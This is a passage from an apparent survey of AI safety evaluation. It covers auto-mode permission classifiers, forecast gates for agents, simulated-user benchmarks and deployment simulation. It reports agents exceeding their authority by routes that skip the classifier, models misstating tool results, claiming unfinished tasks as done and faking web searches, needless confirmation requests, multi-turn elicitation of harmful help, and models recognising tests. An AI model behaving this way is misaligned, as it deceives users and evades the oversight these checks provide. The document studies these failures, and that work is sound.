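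The testers had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so a person reviewing those commands after the classifier would have added very little. People may review requests more carefully when they are rarer or more substantial. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its permission requests.

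besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios, in which the classifier did much worse. It failed to block 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The classifier checked and missed 64 of those 115 actions, which is 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it checked. The other 51 must have taken routes that skip the classifier, such as edits to project files. More than half of the actions in this test exceeded the agent's authority, far more than in ordinary work, and the scenarios deliberately varied how much damage a command could do, so the error rates don't carry over to daily use. The 51 unchecked actions are a more general problem, because improving the classifier would not have stopped them.

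### Forecasts as advice and as a veto

These products don't show what a forecast of later consequences adds. Zhao and colleagues tested this with four language models on two benchmarks. HarnessAudit consists of digital office tasks with limits on the tools, files and data that an agent may use, and IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks. Each agent worked under three conditions:

- It had no forecast.
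- It could ask a world model what a proposed action would lead to, and was free to ignore the answer.
- The world model checked each eligible action, and a gate returned risky ones for revision.

In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and world model. The digital safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation. The completion score gives partial credit. The household column shows the percentage of scored runs in which the agent completed the task and the benchmark confirmed that it did so safely. Each cell lists results with no forecast, with advice and with the gate, in that order.

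| Agent | Digital safety | Digital completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

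On the digital tasks, the gate raised every agent's safety score by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Task completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for Terra, and changed little for the other two agents. Average token use per digital task rose from about 135,000 without a forecast to 850,000 with the gate, a factor of 6.3. On household tasks, token use rose by a factor of 3.2.

Advice was less useful. It lowered Qwen's digital safety score by 3.4 points, by 5.9 when Gemini made the forecasts instead, and by 4.8 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. For the other agents, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 2.6. Changes of one or two points mean little, since Qwen's score without a forecast varied from 76.8 to 78.8 across the three comparisons.

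The household results are weak evidence in either direction, although the differences look more dramatic. Terra's rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower when advice was available, even though it never consulted the world model on these tasks. The drop must therefore have come from chance or the extra instructions about the tool, and a similar effect could account for much of GLM's 7.1-point fall with the gate.

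Gemini's gain of 12.6 points is also uncertain. Its percentages are consistent with 32 safe completions in 157 scored runs without a forecast and 31 in 94 with the gate. If those counts are right, the number of confirmed safe completions hardly changed, and the rate rose because fewer runs were scored. The gate may still have helped, but only if the missing runs resembled the scored ones.

### Why advice often has little effect

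Optional advice helps an agent only if the agent requests it and uses it well. Zhao and colleagues' agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of digital runs. They then changed their next action at least 88% of the time, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%. Some agents treated a favourable forecast as permission. One agent prepared a compliance report and then requested a forecast. The world model found no violations, so the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

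The same difficulty arises even when the forecasts are accurate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of task, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole or moving objects with a robot arm. The models could try out moves in a simulator that copied the real environment. The tasks measured general competence, not safety. The table shows five of the models and the average for all nine.

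| Model | Runs in which it consulted the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Success with required simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Average of all nine | 42% | 37% | 33% | 22% |

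Qian and colleagues trace the failures to three stages. Some agents asked for an unhelpful simulation, often one that tested only their first guess. Others misread the result, or kept simulating and replanning without making progress. They estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predicted outcomes. On a separate set of questions about images, agents could run simulations with a video model, but GPT-5 never did and most of the other models rarely did.

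The sharp drop with a required simulator also has a simpler explanation, which is that simulated moves counted towards the limit of 15 turns per run. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 27% to 4% when it had to simulate first. It made an average of 12.3 simulator calls in runs that lasted 14.4 turns, so it had very few turns left to act. A guard with its own limit would not use up the agent's turns, although it would still take time.

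The paper's counts of runs that the simulator "helped" or "hurt" are also hard to interpret. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the navigation task, the paper counts 15.3% of runs as helped and 15.7% as hurt. But the model consulted the simulator in only 0.3% of those runs, so nearly all the differences must have had another cause. The more reliable finding is that access to an accurate simulator produced no clear average benefit. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should simulate several possibilities and compare them, much as a developer would compare replies A and B, instead of using the simulator to confirm an existing plan.

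### Risks several steps ahead

Forecasts of later steps are less reliable than forecasts of the immediate result. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs. Each model saw the history and a proposed action, then predicted whether the recorded action at a given horizon would break a safety rule. A horizon of one meant the proposed action itself, and a horizon of three meant the action two steps later. Horizons went up to six actions on digital tasks and three on household tasks.

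Several models' risk recall dropped noticeably after the first step, while their overall accuracy remained fairly stable. Accuracy can stay high when recall falls because most actions are harmless. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a forecaster that never flags a risk is 95% accurate but has a risk recall of zero. Some household forecasts improved again at later steps, but for Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks, recall at every later step was below its first-step level in all four versions of the test. Recall stayed comparatively stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict how environments change, when it judged the later risk directly.

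Having the models predict each intermediate step before judging a later action did not reliably work better than having them judge that action directly. When Qwen3.5-27B was given the full safety rules and forecast six actions ahead, the step-by-step forecasts were more accurate overall but had lower recall. An operator who chose between the methods by accuracy would pick the one that missed more risks.

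This test is stricter than a guard's job requires, because it counts a forecast as wrong if the danger comes one action later than predicted, even though the warning might still prompt the right intervention. The recording also contains only one of the ways the agent could have continued, and even an ideal forecaster couldn't know every later action in advance. The measured loss of recall therefore combines ignorance about consequences with uncertainty about what the agent will do next.

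Repeating the check before each action gives the guard another chance to detect a danger as it gets closer. But later checks don't help if an early action has already made failure unavoidable, which is the kind of harm predictive guards are meant to prevent.

### Corrupted forecasts and obstruction

A gate can raise a safety score without useful forecasts, by obstructing the agent. To test this, Zhao and colleagues altered the world model's output before it reached the gate and the agent. In four versions, they removed the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text or filler, or garbled its key words, but kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky. In a fifth, they reversed that judgement, so the gate tended to block actions that the world model had rated safe and pass those it had rated risky.

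They also replaced the forecast with evidence from a sandbox, where they carried out the proposed action on a copy of the environment and checked the result. The table gives the digital scores for Qwen3.5-27B.

| Feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast or gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
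| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversing the forecast gave the highest safety score because the agent got almost nothing done. With Gemini as the agent, reversal gave a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of only 4.7. Nobody would use a gate with such a low completion score, but an evaluation that reported only safety would rank it first.

In the test with irrelevant text, the agent lost the explanation of what was wrong, but the gate still had the world model's real verdict and could block the same kinds of action as before. The result therefore doesn't show that the forecast's content is unimportant. Qwen's safety score stayed high while its completion score fell by 10.5 points, which suggests that explanations mainly help an agent find an acceptable way to finish the task. Gemini's safety and completion scores both fell when its explanations were missing, irrelevant or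 garbled, so it evidently used them for safety too.

Some of the gate's benefit probably comes from obstruction, and the share seems to differ between agents. With normal forecasts, Qwen gained 8.3 points of safety and lost only 1.2 points of completion, so there is little sign that it became safer by doing less. GLM gained 10.1 points of safety and lost 8.4 points of completion, which looks much more like obstruction.

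Better information sometimes helped a lot. Sandbox results raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 with normal forecasts to 82.4 and slightly raised its completion score, but they made almost no difference to GLM's or Qwen's safety score. The sandbox showed only the proposed action's immediate effects, so the agent could still make a mistake later.

Xiong and colleagues' ablations in *JANUS* give stronger evidence that forecasts can help. Giving their guard a summary of the true future helped it stop more attacks without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed, so the improvement didn't come from obstructing harmless work. SafePred's ablations also suggest that forecasts can help, but they cover very few tasks.

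These findings are compatible with the corrupted-forecast test because the experiments changed different parts of the process. Xiong and colleagues changed the information that the guard used to reach its verdict, and they had trained the guard to use that information. Four of Zhao and colleagues' five corruptions changed only what the agent read after the verdict, and their agents had not been specially trained to use forecasts.

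A developer can measure obstruction more directly by also testing a gate that blocks actions at random, at the same rate as the real one. If the two gates give similar safety and completion scores, the forecasts add nothing. Zhao and colleagues did not run this comparison.

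## Testing a new model on simulated users before release

A gate checks one reply or action at a time. Before release, a developer also wants to know which situations lead a new model to give replies like A. To find out, developers commonly run thousands of conversations between the model and simulated users and have a judge grade the transcripts. These simulations start from an invented user with a problem rather than from a candidate response.

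### Building a scenario

A *scenario* is the set of instructions for one such conversation. For the medicine question, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Persona | A 34-year-old delivery driver who lives alone |
| Situation | Stopped taking epilepsy tablets three weeks ago and feels well |
| Hidden aim | Wants to hear that staying off them is fine |
| Number of turns | Six |
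| Grading rule | The model fails if it endorses staying off the tablets without knowing what they are for |

The simulator receives the persona, situation and aim, and the judge receives the grading rule. The model under test sees only the user's messages. Refusal C would pass the grading rule, so a careful developer would add a second rule requiring the response to include something useful, such as referring the user to the doctor who prescribed the tablets.

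The developer also has to decide how to produce the user's messages. If somebody writes them all in advance, every model answers the same messages, which makes the models easy to compare. But if the model gives reply B and asks which medicine it was, the next message won't answer the question. A simulated user that reacts to the model's replies can answer that the tablets were for epilepsy, or can leave. This is more realistic but noisier, because two models, or two runs of the same model, may end up in different conversations.

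### Pre-written messages based on real cases

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used pre-written messages. They collected 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had apparently contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, which gave 2,160 scenarios.

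For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote an average of 19 user messages that followed a clinical model of how the condition develops. In one scenario, a young child first chats about her puppy, later calls the chatbot her secret best friend, and finally panics when it is unavailable. The team sent each scenario's messages one by one to four models, and GPT-5-mini graded whether each reply made the user's situation better, worse or neither.

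Excluding the opening messages, 53% of replies improved the situation, 10% were neutral and 37% made it worse. These overall figures depend heavily on which models the team chose. GPT-5's replies improved the situation 86.7% of the time, compared with 25.8% for Euryale, a community-made model popular for role-play. Euryale produced about 41% of all harmful replies.

The models did better when the danger was explicit. Of the replies that weren't neutral, 52.1% were helpful in the first clinical stage and 65.4% in the fourth. The paper also stresses that 54.8% of the harmful replies came in the first two stages, but about half of all replies would fall there anyway, because 12 of the 24 stages across the six conditions are first or second stages.

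Because the messages are fixed, a user will still get worse in the next stage even if the model has just persuaded them to call for help. The test can show whether a reply was appropriate at that moment, but not whether it would have changed what happened next. The 2,160 scenarios also provide less evidence than the same number of independent scenarios would, since they all derive from 18 cases and one model wrote every message.

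### A simulated user who reacts

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by an overlapping team (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), uses a simulated user who reacts. It covers 809 behaviours from 26 sets of criteria. Of these, 460 are desirable, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 are undesirable, such as excessive flattery. A language model wrote three scenarios for each behaviour, each with a teenage and an adult version. Each of ten models then had one conversation of up to six turns for every version, making 48,540 conversations in total.

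To keep the conversations comparable, each scenario lists what the user should bring up at certain turns, but the simulator generates the wording. For instance, a user choosing between two courses might bring up the enrolment deadline at turn three. When the team repeated some conversations and compared pairs of runs, one run covered a planned point and the other didn't 6.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% without the list.

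The team chose the simulator by having six models play the user in ten scenarios each. Five people rated how realistic the simulated users were without knowing which model played each one. Claude Sonnet 5 came first, 0.42 standard deviations above the average, and Grok 4.3 was second at 0.04. With only ten conversations per model, that lead could well be due to chance.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable one in 53.1%. The avoidance rate ranged from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In conversations about physical health, models usually gave useful information but avoided the undesirable behaviour only 34.9% of the time, mainly because they made diagnoses or recommended medication without a clinician, a fault similar to the one in Reply A.

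The judge reads the whole conversation, so a model can fail even if it corrects itself later. When a user was deciding whether to take a job offer, Terra eventually told them to turn it down. It later admitted it had sounded too certain and went back to discussing the pros and cons. A judge that saw only the last reply would have missed the failure.

### What one conversation per scenario can show

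One conversation per scenario is a good way to estimate a model's average failure rate. If a test has $S$ scenarios with $R$ conversations each, the variance of the average, which measures its random error, is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{SR},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the scenarios differ in difficulty and $\sigma_w^2$ how much the result varies between runs of the same scenario. If the developer can afford a fixed number of conversations, $SR$ is fixed, so the error is smallest when $S$ is as large as possible and $R$ is 1.

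A developer can learn very little about how a model handles a scenario from a single conversation. A model that fails the scenario 95% of the time will still pass about one run in twenty. If two models each fail it half the time, one run of each will give different results half the time, even though the models are equally safe. An average failure rate of 50% across scenarios could mean that the model always fails half of them or that it fails each one half the time. These two problems may need different fixes, and a developer would need to run each scenario repeatedly to tell them apart.

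ImpactBench has six conversations per behaviour for each model. A model that fails 39% of the time would still pass all six about 5% of the time ($0.61^6\approx0.05$), so six passes don't rule out a failure rate that high.

Findings about single behaviours need the same caution, even when they combine all ten models. The paper reports that models suggested small steps for users to try themselves 26.7 percentage points less often with teenagers than with adults, and claimed personal feelings about the user 10 points more often. With three scenarios and ten models, each age group has 30 conversations per behaviour, so these gaps are differences of eight and three conversations. Across all the undesirable behaviours, the models did 2.7 points better with teenagers.

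### Failures over several turns

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how conversation length affects the failure rate of AI companions, which play a friend or partner. They built 1,300 scenarios, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, and ran each with ten models at four conversation lengths. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one turn to 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven.

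Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail. The paper reports when the first unsafe reply occurred in the seven-turn conversations, and this makes it possible to estimate the risk per turn:

| Turns | Conversations with their first unsafe reply here | Risk per turn, if safe until then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 11.3% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

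The risk per turn rises at first and then falls. The fall is probably partly because the less safe models have already failed by then, so more of the remaining conversations involve safer ones. Most of the increase from 9.8% to 28.1% therefore seems to come from the number of replies rather than a growing risk in each. The first turn of a long conversation was also safer than a one-turn test (4.6% unsafe versus 9.8%), probably because a user with only one message has to raise the sensitive matter immediately.

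A low average can hide a specific weakness. GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 3.8% of all conversations but in 27% of those that tested infidelity, such as a companion declaring love for someone else.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, found a much larger gap in conversations with malicious users. In 132 scenarios, they compared making a harmful request in one message with pursuing the same goal over several turns. The harm score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model gave harmful help.

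| Model | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 14.4% |

GPT-5-mini appeared perfectly safe in the one-turn test but gave harmful help in 19 of the longer conversations. The one-turn version states the whole goal at once, which makes it easier to recognise as harmful, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. It is still good evidence that a model can pass a one-turn test but fail when a user pursues the same goal over several turns.

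### Checking the graders

All four studies use a model as the grader, and its mistakes become part of the failure rate. If a model truly fails in a share $p$ of conversations, and the grader has a risk recall of $r$ and a false alarm rate of $f$, the test will report

$$r\,p+f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose the grader is right five times in six, whether the conversation is safe or not. If the model fails half the time, the test will also measure 50%, because missed failures and false alarms cancel out. If the model fails 5% of the time, the test will measure 20%, mostly from false alarms. A grader that is accurate enough for models that fail often can therefore be useless for a much safer one.

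The verdicts of ImpactBench's judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched those of outside experts 83.3% of the time. Nineteen experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the behaviours, but only four behaviours had more than one reviewer. For these four, two reviewers gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, so the human standard was unclear. The judge's own verdicts also varied. When it graded 240 conversations three times each, its verdict changed at least once on 17.5% of them.

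Luna was also one of the ten models tested, and came second on both desirable and undesirable behaviours. Claude Sonnet 5, the simulated user, came third on desirable behaviours. These rankings don't prove favouritism, but developers of such a test could check for it by regrading a sample with an unrelated model.

Some errors come from the rule rather than the judge. One set of criteria concerns intruding on users' planning. When tested for the undesirable behaviours in that set, all ten models failed every conversation, 420 in total. The team says this rule needs an audit before anyone blames the models. Experts considered the example conversations a suitable test of the intended behaviour in only 20 of 33 assessments, and were unsure in ten.

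Liao and colleagues made the most direct comparison with people. Human annotators labelled 390 conversations with three models as safe or unsafe, and the team measured how well three candidate judges agreed with them using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.95 overall, but 57 of the 67 conversations that people called unsafe came from one weak model, GPT-4o mini. On conversations with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rarely failed, Claude's κ was 0.79, and it labelled 7.0% unsafe where people labelled 4.7%. GPT-4o scored 0.78 overall but only 0.11 on Gemini's conversations. Developers should therefore check a judge separately on each model, especially the safest ones.

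The 2025 study by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues leaves a comparison with clinicians to future work, although an author with a background in psychology checked a sample of the scenarios. The grader received each reply without the earlier conversation, so that previous replies would not influence the grade. It also received a description of the scenario, including the expected harm, so it could mark a model down for missing a danger that the user had barely hinted at.

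The grader also seems to have treated refusals inconsistently. In one violent scenario, it graded "I can't help with that" as neutral, while 810 replies it graded as harmful consisted largely of similar refusals. Whether refusal C counts as a failure would depend on whether the grader marked it neutral or harmful. The team also acknowledges that a grader from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models.

Guo and colleagues used WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, and report no comparison with human graders alongside their main results, though people did check the scenarios. The gap between short and long conversations could not come from a classifier bias that is the same in both, but a classifier could raise more false alarms when it has more text to judge.

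### Using the failures to train a guard

A developer can use the failed conversations to train a guard. Liao and colleagues made two examples from each conversation, an unsafe one that ends with the first unsafe reply and a safe one that ends just before it. The guard can then learn what changed with that reply. The researchers trained CompanionGuard, a reactive guard based on Llama Guard 3, on 16,846 such examples.

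CompanionGuard's published scores imply that, on new examples from the same test, it caught 74% of risky replies and wrongly flagged 27% of safe ones. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 separated safe from unsafe replies about as well without being trained on examples from the test. CompanionGuard was mainly better at identifying the kind of harm. Its false alarm rate would be far too high for a system that blocks replies, but the rate may be lower in ordinary use, because the test's safe examples all come from conversations that were about to go wrong.

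The guard did worse on real conversations. In a collection of 1,391, it caught about 32% of the harmful ones and raised false alarms on 8% of the others, judging by its scores. It still did better overall than the original Llama Guard given the same rules, but much of what it had learned evidently applied only to simulated users.

Guo and colleagues trained a predictive guard. Before each reply, it can let the model answer normally, steer it towards a safer answer, or have it ask about the user's purpose or refuse. All the tests of the guard also used simulated users. With it, GPT-5-mini's harm score over several turns fell from 14.4% to 0.8%, and Llama's fell from 86.4% to 9.9%. Each model refused only four more of the 146 harmless requests with the guard than without it. On malicious tasks from another source, Llama's score fell from 73.1% to 15.4%, so the guard did not depend entirely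 on familiar scenarios.

### Why the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use

These tests show whether a model can fail under pressure, so the developers choose difficult situations and persistent users. Reviewers rated the pressure on the model as significant or extreme in 71% of a sample of ImpactBench conversations, and the team warns against treating the benchmark's failure rates as rates in ordinary use.

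The choice of simulator alone can change the rate severalfold. Liao and colleagues ran the same 130 scenarios with four models simulating the user. The table gives the percentage of unsafe conversations.

| Model tested | Gemini 3.8 Flash as user | Gemini 2.5 Flash as user | GPT-5.6 Luna as user | GPT-4o mini as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.1 | 36.7 | 23.1 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.1 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
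| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| All three | 18.7 | 15.2 | 12.1 | 5.1 |

They chose Gemini 3.8 Flash as the simulator for the main test because it exposed the most failures. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but a developer who wanted a realistic failure rate would have no reason to prefer the simulator that gave the highest one. GPT-4o mini was the least safe model with every simulator, so a large difference between models can remain when the simulator changes. The order of the other two models did change, but that result depends on only a few conversations.

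Even with perfectly realistic users, the test would not reveal how often each situation arises. The rate in use is

$$\sum_k w_k f_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of real conversations that involve situation $k$ and $f_k$ is the model's failure rate in that situation. A stress test estimates $f_k$ for the situations its developers thought of, usually at a higher level of pressure than normal, and doesn't estimate $w_k$ at all. The model may also behave differently if it recognises the test.

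Suppose a model gives reply A in 30% of test conversations about stopping a medicine, but would give it in only 10% of real ones because most real users don't insist. If one conversation in 2,000 is about stopping a medicine, a service with 10 million conversations a day would give reply A about 500 times daily. The 10% and the one in 2,000 are invented, and the developer can replace them with real figures only by looking at what real users ask and how the new model answers them.

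## Replaying real conversations through a new model before release

Logs from the model already in use show how often people ask about stopping a medicine. If a developer gives those same questions to an unreleased model, the answers show how often it would reply with A. OpenAI calls this method *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with how three new models later behaved in ChatGPT.

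Real people wrote every user message in these conversations, so the forecast doesn't depend on a simulated user who may be too polite or patient. The simulation ends after one response, however, so it predicts how often the model will give a particular reply, not what happens to the people who receive it.

### The five steps

1. Sample: the developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Each conversation is kept up to that message, and the rest is deleted.
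2. Regenerate: the new model writes the next response.
3. Audit: an automated search looks through the new responses for kinds of fault that nobody has tracked before.
4. Forecast: the developer writes grading instructions for every fault, including any new ones, and freezes them. The share of responses that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. Check: after release, the same frozen graders label real responses from the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

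Let $X$ be the new model and $Y$ the old one, and write $r_c(X\to Y)$ for the rate of fault $c$ when $X$ answers conversations that people had with $Y$. The forecast is that

$$r_c(X)\approx r_c(X\to Y),$$

where $r_c(X)$ is the rate after release.

With the invented figures for the medicine question, one conversation in 2,000 is about stopping a medicine, and the new model gives reply A in 10% of them. A replay of 200,000 conversations would then contain reply A about ten times. A count of ten is consistent with a true average of about 5 to 18 per replay. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, the developer would therefore forecast 500 A replies a day, with a range of roughly 240 to 920.

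Freezing the graders stops the developer from redefining a fault after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the graders accurate. If a grader misses half the cases of a fault in both the replay and real use, the forecast can look perfect even though both measured rates are half the true rates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 faults they tracked, 11 concern content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the others concern misleading behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output. None covers bad medical advice, so a developer who cared about reply A would have to add a grader for that fault. The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and the team left out business accounts and conversations with attachments. The forecasts therefore provide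 little information about users who, for example, upload a photo of the label on their tablets.

### Predicting which faults will become more common

OpenAI's usual safety tests include a set of hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether a fault would become more or less common with the next model. The hard prompts cover nine kinds of content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

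Three of the six misses for the hard prompts concern extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, both close to guessing. Small changes matter less, but nobody can tell before release which ones will be small.

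The team also compared the size of the forecast rates with the real ones. Over all 20 faults and three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but any sensible forecast would correlate well because some faults are far more common than others with every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes each fault will be exactly as common as it was with the previous model. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

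The table shows six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in faults per 100,000 responses.

| Fault | Previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
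| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results is impressive because the rate tripled, and a developer could not have predicted that from the previous model's figures. The last two rows are more worrying than their number suggests, because in both the simulation predicted a large improvement but the fault became more common. A developer who relied on it would have been falsely reassured.

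### No clear gain over last time's rates

Before analysing the outcomes, the team registered a statistical test of whether the simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates. It was not. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 faults but slightly worse on average, with a p-value of 0.66. (A p-value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a real improvement.)

The test scores a forecast rate $p$ by how surprising it makes the real result. If graders find a fault in $K$ of $N$ responses, the penalty is

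$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr].$$

Because the penalty is an average over all responses, common faults count for more than rare ones. Three faults account for almost all of the result, since the differences for the other 17 nearly cancel out. The simulation did much worse on false facts and on the browser calculator, but its gain on tool results nearly offset its loss on false facts.

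Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes the old rate very hard to beat as a prediction. The simulation was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, compared with 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. However, grouping the faults this way favours the simulation, because the old rate is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group.

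The team first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the replay and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods.

| Forecasts | p-value against the previous rates | p-value against the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
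| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

So the only forecasts OpenAI made before the release failed both tests. Revising a forecast without seeing the outcome is a reasonable way to test a better method, and the team reports every version, including a correction that weakened its own case. But a developer deciding whether to release a model would have only forecasts like those in the first row.

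### Tracing a 21-fold error

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for what OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, in which the model opens its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had looked something up. The real rate was about 21 times the forecast.

A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The traffic is then the right traffic, so any remaining gap comes from the replay. The total error is the product of the two parts:

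$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{imperfect replay}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}}_{\text{changed traffic}}.$$

For calculator hacking, the left side is $35.2/1.7\approx21$. The team reports that with a perfect replay, the largest error for any fault would have been about 2.5-fold, so changed traffic can explain at most a factor of 2.5. The imperfect replay must account for the remaining factor of at least $21/2.5\approx8$. Even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the replay would have found at most about 4 cases per 100,000 responses, compared with a true rate of 35.

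The two parts can also cancel each other out. If changed traffic halves the rate of a fault and the replay misses half the cases, the forecast will be exactly right by accident. A good forecast for one release therefore doesn't guarantee that the replay is realistic.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay generated responses through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, most of the largest errors should shrink. The remaining traffic error could be harder to remove, because fault rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation. The team's analysis suggests replaying only the most recent conversations, which they had not done for these forecasts.

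Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit can discover new faults. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later found that an audit of simulated responses would have detected it before release. This result is encouraging, but it concerns a single, fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new faults. If the audit detects every kind of fault that occurs at least ten times, as the team assumes, this rules out new faults that occur in more than about one in 35,000 responses.

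### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, which would make the test underestimate how often it fails. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Replayed conversations should cause little of it, because they contain real users' requests and lack the usual signs of a test.

Williams and colleagues compared replays with real traffic and six groups of standard tests, using GPT-5.2 throughout. One copy of the model read each finished conversation and judged whether it came from a test. Other copies checked the model's private reasoning, the text it writes before answering, for mentions of being tested or thoughts about how it was being monitored.

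| Measure | Real traffic | Replays | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning considers the monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

On all three measures, replays were far closer to real traffic than most standard tests were. The zeros in the second row come from tests of ability, such as mathematics problems, where nothing suggests that honesty is being checked. Replays still differ from real traffic. The percentages in the second row correspond to about 54 real conversations and 21 replayed ones out of roughly 300,000 each, a difference too large to be due to chance.

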